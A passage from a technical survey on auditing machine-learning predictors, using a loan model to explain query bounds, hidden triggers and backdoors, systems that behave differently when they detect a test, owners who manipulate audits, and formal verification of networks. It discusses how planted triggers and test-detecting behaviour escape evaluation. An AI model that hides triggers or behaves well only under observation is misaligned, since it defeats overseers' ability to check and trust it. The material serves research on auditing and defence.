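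The three cases have different remedies. More queries would expose the untested pair. If the software treats customers differently from the auditor, queries from the auditor's account would never reveal it, but requests that look like customers' might. No request would show that the program reads the protected fact, so someone has to look at the code.

### Violations on a small unknown set

Suppose h breaks rule R on exactly one of its 524,288 pairs, and the bad pair is equally likely to be any of them. An auditor who checks m different pairs finds it with probability m/524,288, so the auditor needs 498,074 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. If the auditor draws pairs at random and may repeat them, the same chance requires about 1.57 million checks.

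As with rule P, letting each answer guide the next query does not help. The compliant predictor h₀ matches h on every pair except the bad one, so both give the same answers until the auditor reaches the bad pair. The auditor therefore follows the same list of m pairs as in an audit of h₀, and succeeds only if the bad pair is on it. An auditor who makes random choices is picking one of several such lists at random. The chance of success, averaged over all positions of the bad pair, is still m/524,288, so for at least one position it is no better than that. This holds even if the auditor knows the whole table of h₀ in advance.

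If there are K bad pairs in random positions, the chance that m checks include at least one is at most mK/524,288, so 95% detection takes at least 498,074/K checks. The number actually needed is higher, about 136,000 for ten bad pairs. Ajarra and Basu use a similar arrangement for part of their lower bound on comparing groups. They take one central function and several others that each differ from it on a single comparison, and spread the probability evenly over those comparisons.

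Adaptive queries help when ordinary answers give clues to where the violation is, as the paths of a decision tree can. In the worst case there are no clues, and the number of checks needed grows with the size of the table. With 40 facts per applicant, a 95% chance of finding a single bad pair requires 522 billion checks, which would take more than 16 years at 1,000 per second.

### Inputs that are rare in the test and common in use

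One bad pair may do little harm while applicants resemble those in the test. The harm is greater if the predictor misbehaves on inputs that are rare in the test but common in deployment. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calls such inputs triggers. They have probability ε under the test distribution and at least δ in deployment, and each raises the expected loss by L.

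Compare this predictor with a safe one that gives the same output on every other input. With probability (1 − ε)^m, a random sample of m test inputs contains no trigger. The auditor then sees the same outputs from both predictors and must report the same estimate of the risk. Since the true risks differ by at least δL, the errors of that estimate for the two predictors add up to at least δL. For one of them, the expected error is therefore at least

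(δL/2)(1 − ε)^m.

Srivastava's longer argument gives half of this bound, (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. Suppose a broker sends in one applicant in 10,000 during the test and half of all applicants afterwards, and the predictor breaks rule P for every applicant the broker sends. Srivastava's bound then implies that after 1,000 random checks, the auditor's estimate of the violation rate will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average, either for this predictor or for its safe counterpart. The direct argument raises that minimum to 23 points.

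The bound assumes that the auditor cannot influence which inputs are sampled, has no access to deployment, and sees entirely normal outputs except on triggers. Srivastava also assumes that outputs on triggers differ completely from safe ones, but the proof does not need this, because any overlap would only make the two predictors harder to tell apart. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that developers test on data with little snow and a customer then drives in a snowy region. An auditor who thinks of snow can test the car in snow, so the example shows a poor choice of test inputs more than a fault that testing cannot find.

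The bound falls to (εL/4)(1 − mε) when the auditor chooses the queries. The proof must hold for every query strategy, so it scatters the triggers at random over all inputs. Each new query then hits a trigger with probability ε, whatever the earlier answers were, but the triggers also have an average probability of only ε in deployment. With ε = 1/10,000, the bound is at most 0.0025 percentage points, too small to show that a large risk could stay hidden. The bound also requires deployment inputs to be too varied for m queries to cover. The paper's extension to triggers whose outputs differ only partly from safe ones cannot be right as stated. Its full formula gives zero when the outputs differ completely, but the original theorem gives a positive bound in that case.

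The hidden risk can be large only if someone in deployment knows where the triggers are. Srivastava constructs such a case with a trapdoor one-way function, f, which is easy to compute but which only the holder of a secret can reverse. Each input has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger if f(π) = x. The holder of the secret can find a suitable π for any x, so every deployment input can be a trigger. If each part is n bits long, a random input is a trigger with probability 2^−n. The auditor must not be able to compute f, because they could then make a trigger by picking any π and setting x = f(π).

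The cryptography is unnecessary when the auditor sees only outputs. A predictor that misbehaves whenever the input contains a secret 128-bit password is just as hard to detect, because even an auditor with unlimited computing power finds the password in m queries with probability at most m/2^128. Cryptography matters when the auditor can read the code or probe the model's internals, and Srivastava gives separate bounds for those cases.

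### Behaviour that depends on being tested

A deployed system may also react to facts outside the applicant's file, such as the sender's account or the time of day. Suppose the lender's software reads one extra fact, z, which is 1 for requests from the auditor and 0 for all others. The table then has 2,097,152 rows, and the auditor can see only the half with z = 1. The auditor could query all 1,048,576 files and still learn nothing about the answers customers get.

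Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a theorem about what such a test can identify. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action, depending on the interaction so far and on a signal correlated with the evaluation. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The test covers a finite set of interactions.
- Some of the possible policies can respond to the signal.
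- Two different policies behave identically in every interaction that the test covers and differently elsewhere.

These two policies then produce the same distribution of test results, so no rule for reading the results can distinguish them. When a policy complies during a finite test, the auditor learns only that it is one of the policies that would behave this way in the test.

The last assumption nearly states the conclusion. The proof makes no real use of the signal, so the theorem would apply equally to a loan predictor with one untested pair. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility, and it is most useful as a statement of what a passed test supports. The result also doesn't depend on why the behaviour changes. A system that has overfitted to the format of its tests and one that responds to signs of a test in order to pursue something else afterwards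 look the same during the test.

A corollary bounds how much a system's behaviour can change between tests and real use, based on how well the system can tell them apart. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the best guess from everything the system can observe is right with probability p. The probability of any given action can then differ between them by at most 2p − 1, which is 14 percentage points if p = 0.57. Santos-Grueiro states the bound as √(2I), where I is the information that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test. This gives nearly the same figure here. If the observations carry no such information, the probability of each action must be the same in tests and real use.

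Those observations include the inputs. An auditor who sends a random sample of real files through the same channel as customers comes close to meeting the condition. Chosen queries are easier to recognise. Two files that differ only in the protected fact and arrive a minute apart suggest an audit, as does the file of a man on maternity leave. The auditor can send the two files from different accounts on different days, but each pair then takes more work. Chosen queries find violations of rule R faster than random samples do if the system treats them like customers' files, but may find none if it detects the audit.

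### Equal outputs, different workings

Santos-Grueiro also notes that a test narrows down what a system does but does not, in general, reveal why. The reason doesn't matter for rule R, which concerns only the table, but it does matter for a ban on reading the protected fact.

People often care about a system's reasons because they want to predict its untested behaviour. Suppose one chatbot refuses to help with fraud because it works out what the request would lead to, and another because the request matches a list of phrases. If the two gave the same answer to every possible request, their different reasons would not affect users, at least until somebody retrained one of them. If they agree only on the tested requests, the difference matters a great deal, but the auditor's problem is then incomplete testing, and rewording a request may reveal the difference.

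### The functions that still fit the answers

The owner may also adapt to the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers an owner who answers honestly and later replaces the predictor, perhaps with a more profitable one. The new predictor must give the same answers on the audited inputs, because the auditor could repeat those queries. The auditor knows the hypothesis class H and the distribution D, and wants to measure μ(h), the share of one group that gets loans minus the share of the other.

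The version space is the set of functions in H that agree with every answer the auditor received on the queried inputs S. The μ-diameter is the difference between the largest and smallest gaps among these functions. If it is at most 2ε, the auditor can report the midpoint of those two gaps and be within ε of the true gap, whichever of these functions the owner deploys. Yan and Zhang call such an audit manipulation-proof.

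An accurate estimate can be far from manipulation-proof. In an example from *Active Fairness Auditing*, every function in H refuses all members of one group, while the n members of the other group can receive any combination of decisions. The number of random queries needed to estimate the gap in approval rates to within 1/4 with 90% probability does not depend on n. But if the owner's predictor refuses everybody and the auditor has queried n/2 members of the second group, the owner can switch to a predictor that grants loans to the n/2 members who were not queried. This moves the gap from 0 to 1/2 without contradicting any answer. A manipulation-proof audit needs a number of queries proportional to n.

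Yan and Zhang describe the best deterministic strategy as a game. For each possible query, the auditor works out how many more queries would be needed after the less helpful answer, then picks the query with the smallest number. Even approximating this number is intractable under standard assumptions. Yan and Zhang also give a practical algorithm.

1. Guess a predictor that fits the answers so far.
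2. Among the functions in H that agree with the guess on a chosen set of inputs, find the one with the largest gap and the one with the smallest.
3. If the two gaps differ by more than 2ε, enlarge the set so that it rules out at least one of the two, and query the added inputs.
4. If an answer contradicts the guess, start again with a new guess. Stop when all the answers match and the two gaps differ by at most 2ε.

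This takes more queries than the best deterministic strategy, by a factor that depends on the number of wrong guesses and on the logarithms of the sizes of H and the input space.

### Models that can fit any answers

Knowledge of H helps because each answer rules out functions that behave differently elsewhere. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, ask what happens when H contains every function. For women and men, they prove that the μ-diameter is then

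2 − (share of women queried + share of men queried).

The gap is largest if the owner grants loans to all unqueried women and refuses all unqueried men, and smallest if the owner does the reverse. The difference between these extremes, the diameter, is the unqueried share of women plus the unqueried share of men. It doesn't depend on the answers or on which individuals in each group are queried. No query strategy can therefore reduce it more than random sampling that queries the same number of women and the same number of men as that strategy. The auditor can still decide how to divide the queries between the groups, and a query in the smaller group reduces the diameter more.

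The sample of 7,490 women and 7,490 men was enough to test for a 5-point gap, but it covers 1.4% of each half of the loan table, so the μ-diameter falls only from 2 to 1.97. To guarantee the estimate to within 5 points whatever the owner does next, the auditor would have to query 95% of the table, or 996,148 rows. The sample is still good evidence about the predictor that produced the answers, but it places almost no limit on which predictor the owner can switch to.

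Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate that an owner who can use any function can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if reversed, B is the number of audited inputs and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose a predictor grants loans to 60% of 5,000 men and 55% of 5,000 women. The gap would widen if the owner reversed the decision for any of the 2,000 men refused loans or the 2,750 women granted them, so N = 4,750. Even if the auditor knows all the decisions and chooses the best 1,000 inputs to query, the owner can widen the gap from 5 to 80 percentage points.

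Such an audit would query only men who were refused loans and women who were granted them, so it would badly misrepresent the predictor. If the audit must instead include equal numbers of men and women and estimate the gap to within 3 points, the owner can widen the gap by at least 84 points. In experiments on three datasets, Verma and colleagues found that the owner could widen it by less than this, because logistic regression and the neural networks they used cannot fit every set of answers. Larger audits reduced the possible widening further but did not eliminate it.

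Real hypothesis classes usually contain more than a few simple functions but not every function. Godinot and colleagues illustrate this with dictionary models, which store the answers for m inputs and output "refuse" for the rest. With 300 people in one group, 700 in the other and m = 10, the μ-diameter is below 0.05 before the auditor queries the model. With m = 700, the μ-diameter is still 1.67 after 100 queries in the smaller group that all return "refuse", the same as if the owner could use any function.

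They also tested 500 combinations of model type and settings on three datasets, using linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees. They measured each combination's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, and its manipulability by the average μ-diameter after a random audit of 10% of the data. Manipulability rose with capacity and came close to its maximum of 2 on two of the datasets.

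The settings that gave the most accurate predictions on new data were usually easy to audit, with a μ-diameter near zero on the two larger datasets. But an owner who chose the most manipulable settings within a model type typically lost less than 1% in accuracy. The owner's interest in accuracy therefore does little to protect an auditor from manipulation. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or should require owners to supply certificates.

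They also claim that the theorem extends to models that can fit any audit set and still predict well elsewhere. The bound they give for this case is never above zero when the auditor queries the same share of each group, so it proves nothing there. The idea is still sound, because an owner who can match the audited answers while granting loans to nearly all the remaining women and refusing nearly all the remaining men, or the reverse, can vary the gap almost as much as if every function were available.

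### What the auditor knows beforehand

An owner can also cheat during the audit by sending the auditor altered answers while customers continue to get the original ones. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, ask when an auditor can detect this using knowledge of the task. The auditor's prior is the set of predictors that an honest owner might plausibly use. The auditor checks whether the answers give both groups the same loan rate and whether they come from a predictor in this set.

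If the owner knows the set, the second check is useless, because the owner can answer with a predictor that is both plausible and fair. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that such a predictor exists, since otherwise the auditor could conclude without an audit that the owner is unfair. The argument also applies when the prior is the owner's hypothesis class, because the owner disclosed it.

The auditor therefore needs private information, such as n past applicants with the correct decisions. A predictor counts as plausible if its answers lie within a distance τ of these labels. The owner, who cannot see the labels, changes as few answers as possible to equalise the loan rates, and the auditor detects the manipulation if the altered answers lie more than τ from the labels. Let r be the distance from the labels to the nearest fair set of answers, divided by τ. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues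 assume that the owner's original answers are equally likely to lie anywhere within τ of the labels. The probability of detection is then

1 − (1/W) · [J + r(1 − r²)^((n−1)/2)],

where W is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2 and J is the same integral from 0 to arccos r. The paper has a minus sign in place of the plus, which produces probabilities above 1 for some values, and its simplified lower bound has the same error.

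If the labels are perfectly fair, r = 0 and the auditor never detects the manipulation, because making the answers fair does not move them farther from the labels. Suppose the labels show a 10-point gap between two equally large groups, and the auditor tolerates answers that disagree with up to 25% of the labels. Then r = 0.1, and the auditor's chance of detecting the manipulation is about 20% with 100 labelled applicants and 98% with 1,000.

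These figures are probably too optimistic. When n is large, almost all the points within τ of the labels are at a distance very close to τ. The assumption therefore implies that an honest owner's answers already have nearly the largest permitted error, so a few changes push them over the limit. An owner with a more accurate predictor can change more answers without exceeding it.

In experiments on photographs of celebrities and American employment data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues altered the answers that an auditor sees, using four standard methods for making predictors fairer. These methods could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. The researchers then set the detection threshold at the error rate of the best model they had trained, and increased the auditor's sample from 100 to 5,000. The gap that an owner could hide fell to zero in only one of four cases, where the task was to tell whether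 a person in a photograph was smiling. Altered answers stand out on an easy task because all honest predictors have similarly low error rates. On a harder task, they can pass for ordinary mistakes.

### How far the worst case applies

Much of this concerns the worst case. Srivastava concedes that the bounds do not show that typical trained models have hidden triggers, and a learning algorithm does not usually place its errors where an auditor will miss them. This is reassuring when the owner has no reason to deceive and nobody has tampered with the training. It is much less reassuring when the owner could lose a market by failing the audit, because the most manipulable settings reduced accuracy only slightly in the experiments by Godinot and colleagues.

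Restricting the hypothesis class avoids many of the lower bounds. Yan and Zhang point out that for scorecards with a threshold fixed at zero and well-behaved distributions, active learning takes about d·log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of facts. With d = 20 and ε = 0.01, that is about 92 queries, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for random sampling (1/ε²). Learning the scorecard also makes the audit manipulation-proof, because every scorecard that still fits the answers has nearly the same gap. For scorecards with any threshold and normally distributed data, *Active Fairness Auditing* shows that about d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, are necessary and sufficient to estimate the gap, but this result does not cover later changes to the scorecard.

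To use such a result, the auditor has to know that the owner uses a scorecard without hidden exceptions, which queries can miss. A regulator could require lenders to use scorecards and could inspect their code to enforce the rule. Auditing the loan rates would then take few queries, but only because someone had inspected the code as well as the outputs.

A more general reply is that nobody can interpret a test without a theory of the model, so the problem is not limited to audits. It applies to good results as much as to bad ones. A model that answers every question in a chemistry exam correctly might be a lookup table containing only those answers. Few people would take this possibility seriously for a modern language model, but their confidence comes from their beliefs about training and generalisation. Earlier models' success on new questions doesn't remove the need for those beliefs,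 since those results also came from finite tests.

This reply is too strong in two cases. A counterexample to rule P proves a breach whatever the model is. And if an auditor draws a random sample from D, the bound on the average violation rate holds for every possible h, including one designed by an adversary. The bound requires only that users' inputs also come from D and that the same function answers them. An auditor who chooses the test inputs by hand, or whose tests the system may detect, cannot rely on it. That auditor has to explain why the tested answers should be representative, using evidence from outside the test, such as the training data or the code.

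## Deciding from the code or the weights

An auditor who has the predictor's code and weights can run it on their own computer as often as they like. The owner doesn't see which inputs the auditor tries, and the software can no longer recognise the auditor's account, though it may still detect that it is running outside its usual environment. Most importantly, the code and weights fully describe h, so the auditor may be able to prove a claim about every input, for example by showing from the code that the program never reads the protected fact.

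A trained network is rarely so easy to read because, although its weights determine every row of the table, each output depends on many weights at once. Access to code helped the tests of outcome indistinguishability only as far as a program can analyse code, and an auditor with the weights faces the same limit.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Several papers use a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 to argue that no auditor could settle such questions in general. The theorem covers programs that may run forever on some inputs, and properties that depend only on the function a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

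To prove this, suppose a decider for the property exists. Assume that a program that never stops on any input lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property, which is equally hard to decide). Pick a program G that has the property. Given any program M and input i, write a new program that runs M on i, ignores the result, and then runs G on its own input. If M stops on i, the new program computes the same function as G, so it has the property. If M never stops on i, the new program never stops on any input, so it lacks the property. Applying the decider to the new program would therefore show whether M stops on i, but Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every M and i.

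*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to a judge that accepts or refuses each pair of input and output. The proof sketch omits the step about the program that never stops, and the argument fails for some properties without it. The paper also gives a more intuitive version, in which a model contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

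The theorem shows that no single procedure can give a correct verdict on every program. It does not rule out a procedure that sometimes answers "unknown", or a correct verdict on one particular predictor. The loan predictor always stops and has 1,048,576 inputs, so a computer can run it on all of them. Melo and colleagues make the same point about any network that reads L bits and always stops, since 2^L runs are enough to decide the question. For a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, however, L is 24,576, so the question is decidable in principle, but no computer could try every input.

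Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite system is decidable, though possibly intractable. He objects that, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide which safety statements hold for all finite systems. This matters to someone who wants to certify in advance whatever a system might turn itself into, but an auditor judging one finite predictor does not need such a guarantee.

If a system is guaranteed to stop and its inputs are limited, its other properties become decidable. Melo and colleagues are wrong to claim that the guarantee of stopping is enough. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs another program, M, for n steps, and grants a loan if M has stopped by then. The first program always stops, but deciding whether it ever grants a loan means deciding whether M ever stops. A language model with a maximum length for its prompt and answer meets both conditions. An agent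 that calls the model in a loop may not, and Melo and colleagues recommend limiting the number of steps.

Their main proposal is to build systems from parts already proved acceptable. A filter can check each output and replace a bad one with a safe default. For rule P, a wrapper around h refuses every applicant without verified income and passes all other files to h. A filter that sees one output at a time cannot enforce rule R, but a wrapper can set the protected fact to "no" in every file before h reads it. Both rows of each pair then get the same decision. These wrappers provably satisfy their rules for any h that halts, even one an adversary designed, as long as the lender deploys the wrapper with h. But this approach requires a rule that a program can apply. Nobody knows how to write such a wrapper for corrigibility, and a human judge is too slow to approve every output.

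In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes the use of Rice's theorem on other grounds. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued in 2021 that the theorem makes the containment of an intelligent machine undecidable. Fox develops a separate formalism for machine traits and finds that the theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has a given trait. A trait that the theorem does not cover may still be undecidable. For example, whether a program ever reads the protected fact is not a property of the function it computes, so the theorem does not apply. But a decider for this question would also solve the halting problem, because a program that runs M on i and reads the fact only afterwards will read it exactly when M halts on i.

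### Why finite networks are still hard

Many networks alternate weighted sums with the function max(0, z), called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks over all inputs is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists.

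The reason is that a small network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem called 3-SAT, one gets a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and must say whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the hidden unit

max(0, C − A − B)

equals 1 if this clause is violated and 0 otherwise. One such unit per clause, added together, counts the violated clauses. Let the network grant a loan if the count is below 1/2. It then grants a loan to somebody exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an auditor who could quickly check the rule "never grant" could quickly solve 3-SAT.

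If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, fractions might satisfy the sum without solving the puzzle. For each input x, two more units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The auditor then checks whether any input makes both the total of these terms and the count of violated clauses zero. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses an encoding of this size, with c + 2v hidden units for c clauses and v variables. The benchmark contains 50 puzzles with solutions and 50 without, so the organisers know the right verdicts and can catch faulty verifiers.

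Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an even worse result for a simplified kind of transformer, for which verifying simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete. He notes that these worst-case results do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. A network trained on loan files was not built to encode a puzzle, and an auditor can only find out how hard it is to verify by trying.

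### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units,

a = max(0, x − y) and b = max(0, y − x).

The network outputs a score s = a + b, and the lender grants the loan if s exceeds a threshold t. Suppose the network handles only applicants without verified income, so the auditor wants to prove that none of them can get a loan.

The simplest method, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Both x − y and y − x lie between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and s lies between 0 and 2. If t = 2.5, the auditor can approve. If t = 0.5, the auditor can reject, because x = 1 and y = 0 give a score of 1. If t = 1.5, interval bounds cannot prove compliance and no search will find a counterexample, so the answer remains "unknown".

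The bound is loose because it allows a and b to be 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both larger and smaller than y. An exact search rules this out by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, then b = 0 and s = x − y, which is at most 1. The other case is the same with x and y swapped. The score therefore never exceeds 1, so the auditor can approve at t = 1.5.

Each split fixes a hidden unit as on or off. Once all units are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds its largest output. But splitting k units can produce 2^k cases, so an exact verifier is designed to split as few as possible.

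Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. With z = x − y, this gives a ≤ (z + 1)/2 and b ≤ (−z + 1)/2. The z cancels when the two are added, so s ≤ 1 without any splitting. Linear bounds keep the connection between the two units, which interval bounds lose. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises such linear bounds on graphics processors and splits the problem when the bounds don't settle the question.

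A sound verifier never approves a predictor that breaks the criterion, but whether it answers "unknown" can depend on how the owner wrote the function. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. An owner could do the same on purpose. If the auditor treats "unknown" as a rejection, the owner has a reason to make the network easy to verify.

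### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN ranked first of seven tools. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against 12 others. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with an AI coding assistant, came second.

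The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems. The examples below show their range, though a problem's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved it.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A controller's safety conditions hold in every state within fixed bounds |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is appropriate throughout a range of flight situations |
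| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to a given image leave its label unchanged |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The same |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one pixel, several or all leave the label unchanged |

Verifiers check properties over a whole space of inputs for small networks with few inputs, but for large image classifiers they check only inputs close to particular photographs. Verification of small networks has improved considerably. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed each tool 116 seconds per property.

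Ladner and colleagues report a separate test that indicates how often verification succeeds. It ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds to prove that no permitted change to the pixels would alter a correct label. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%. The table shows the outcomes for two classifiers of small colour images, where each colour value may change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Its figures rest on the assumption that timeouts occurred only on correctly classified images.

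| Outcome | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on the original image | 16.46% | 14.63% |
| A permitted change alters the correct label | 10.92% | 10.76% |
| Timeout | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Certified | 66.04% | 60.28% |

The wider network has a lower certified accuracy only because the verifier timed out on more of its images. The verifier found fewer failures on it, and its true robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network. An auditor who approved the network with the higher certified accuracy might pick the less robust one. The certificates also don't cover new photographs. To claim that the standard network is robust on about 66% of images from D, the auditor has to treat the 10,000 test images as a random sample from D, with an error of up to about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

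Rule R requires a verifier to compare two runs of the same network. The competition's original specification language could not express this directly. In 2026 the organisers introduced a version that can, and one of the new benchmarks tests monotonicity for ACAS Xu. For earlier tools, an auditor could build a larger network containing two copies of h.

A verifier's "approve" is only as reliable as the verifier. The competition gives 10 points for a correct verdict of either kind, 0 for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong verdict, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can penalise a false proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample or the benchmark has a known solution. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, sometimes reports a property as proved after a search that only samples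 the network's outputs, and its developer says these results are unsound.

Rounding is another problem. Many verifiers are built on exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, and the order of the operations can change the result. A network could therefore satisfy a rule in exact arithmetic and break it on the lender's machine. Since 2026 the organisers have checked counterexamples by running the network in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample can no longer be used to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment makes the results reproducible, but that they still depend on the implementation. An auditor therefore needs a proof that allows for rounding, or a safety margin larger than any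 rounding error.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the weights

Verifiers treat the network as a set of equations, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm the weights implement. An explanation of that algorithm can shorten a proof about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), on small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers.

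With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The researchers found that the model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. A proof can therefore bound how strongly the model attends to the largest number and how reliably it copies it, then assume the worst case for the rest of the sequence. The number of steps in one such strategy grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and 64³ is only 262,144. Still shorter proofs replace the weight matrices with simpler ones and bound the effect of what is left out.

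The shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees. Across 151 trained models and 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that explanations closer to what the model computes gave tighter bounds. Their main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure added up. If a proof leaves out 100 terms, each of size 0.01 and with an unpredictable sign, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a sum of 1. In a larger model, many such allowances can make the guarantee worthless.

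Two later papers extend the method. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that learn to combine the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of these networks gave no useful guarantee, which suggests they left out something important. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied layers of ReLU units, which had been the main bottleneck. They interpreted such a layer as approximating an integral, with each unit contributing one rectangle, and used this to bound the layer's behaviour in time proportional to the number of weights.

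An auditor who wants to know only the average accuracy can estimate it with less work from a random sample, since fewer than 20,000 sequences are enough to get within one percentage point. A compact proof avoids the sample's chance of error, but a guarantee of 99% accuracy still allows up to 167,772 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. To rule out a particular failure, the auditor needs a proof that addresses that failure specifically. How useful compact proofs are to auditors depends on whether they scale to models with far too many inputs to test, and the published proofs cover models small enough to test exhaustively.

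### Detecting a planted change

A developer or an intruder may have altered the function so that it misbehaves on a secret input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when such a change can be detected and describes a game between an attacker and a defender.

1. The attacker chooses a function f from a known class, and a distribution D.
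2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker produces a function f* in the same class that differs from f at x* but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input from D, or f* with the input x*, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could pick an input for which either output would look normal.

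If the class can be learned, the defender can win without knowing f. They draw m random inputs, record the received function's outputs, and learn a function g from these examples alone. If g disagrees with the received function on the suspect input, they report a planted change. The examples are unlikely to include any altered inputs, so g is close to f even when the defender received f*. If g has an error rate of at most α, except with probability δ, the defender misses a planted change with probability at most mε + α + δ and raises a false alarm with probability at most α + δ.

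For example, let f be a scorecard over 20 yes/no facts that refuses everybody, and let f* be a scorecard that grants a loan to only one applicant. If D is uniform, ε is 1/1,048,576. There are fewer than 2^400 scorecards over 20 facts, and a standard counting argument shows that 28,187 examples are enough for α = δ = 0.01. The defender then misses the change with probability at most 4.7% and raises a false alarm with probability at most 2%. The defender only has to judge the applicant they are given, whereas searching all the inputs for the altered row would take up to 1,048,576 queries.

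With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends mainly on the VC dimension V of the class. Roughly, the defender can win if and only if ε is far below 1/V. V is 21 for the scorecards but 1,048,576 for the class of all loan tables, where the defender can't tell a single altered row from any other.

Reading the code can make detection easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues show this for decision trees of limited size. Suppose D is uniform, the trees have at most 50 leaves, and the attacker may change at most one input in a million. The defender raises the alarm if the applicant reaches a rare leaf, meaning one that covers at most one input in 1,000. In an unaltered tree, rare leaves cover at most 5% of inputs in total, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Suppose that neither f nor f* sends the trigger to a rare leaf. The two leaves it reaches then overlap on more than one input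 in a million, because the overlap fixes no more facts than the two leaves do together. The trees disagree throughout the overlap, so the attacker has changed more inputs than allowed. The defender can therefore miss the change only if the original tree sent the random trigger to a rare leaf, which happens at most 5% of the time.

In this game the defender must recognise a trigger when it arrives, while an auditor must usually reach a verdict beforehand, without seeing the trigger. A successful defence would therefore support approving the predictor only if a monitor checks each input during use. The guarantee also depends on the class of functions the predictor belongs to. Under cryptographic assumptions, some planted changes are undetectable by any efficient test, even one with access to all the weights.

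### Probing the activations

The auditor can also look for signs of a hidden trigger in the model's activations. Srivastava analyses a probe that does this, flagging inputs that appear to activate a trigger. Its sensitivity α₁ is the share of triggers it flags, and its specificity α₀ is the share of other inputs it leaves unflagged. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a coin flip.

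If triggers make up a share p of deployment inputs, the probe flags a share q = γp + 1 − α₀, where α₀ is its specificity and γ is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. The auditor measures q and solves for p. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, then by Hoeffding's inequality 1,153 deployment inputs are enough to estimate p to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Rarely flagged inputs don't prevent this calculation, because the auditor applies the probe to inputs from actual use.

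Srivastava also claims a bound for the expected loss in deployment. To estimate it to within ε_R, except with probability η, it should be enough to take

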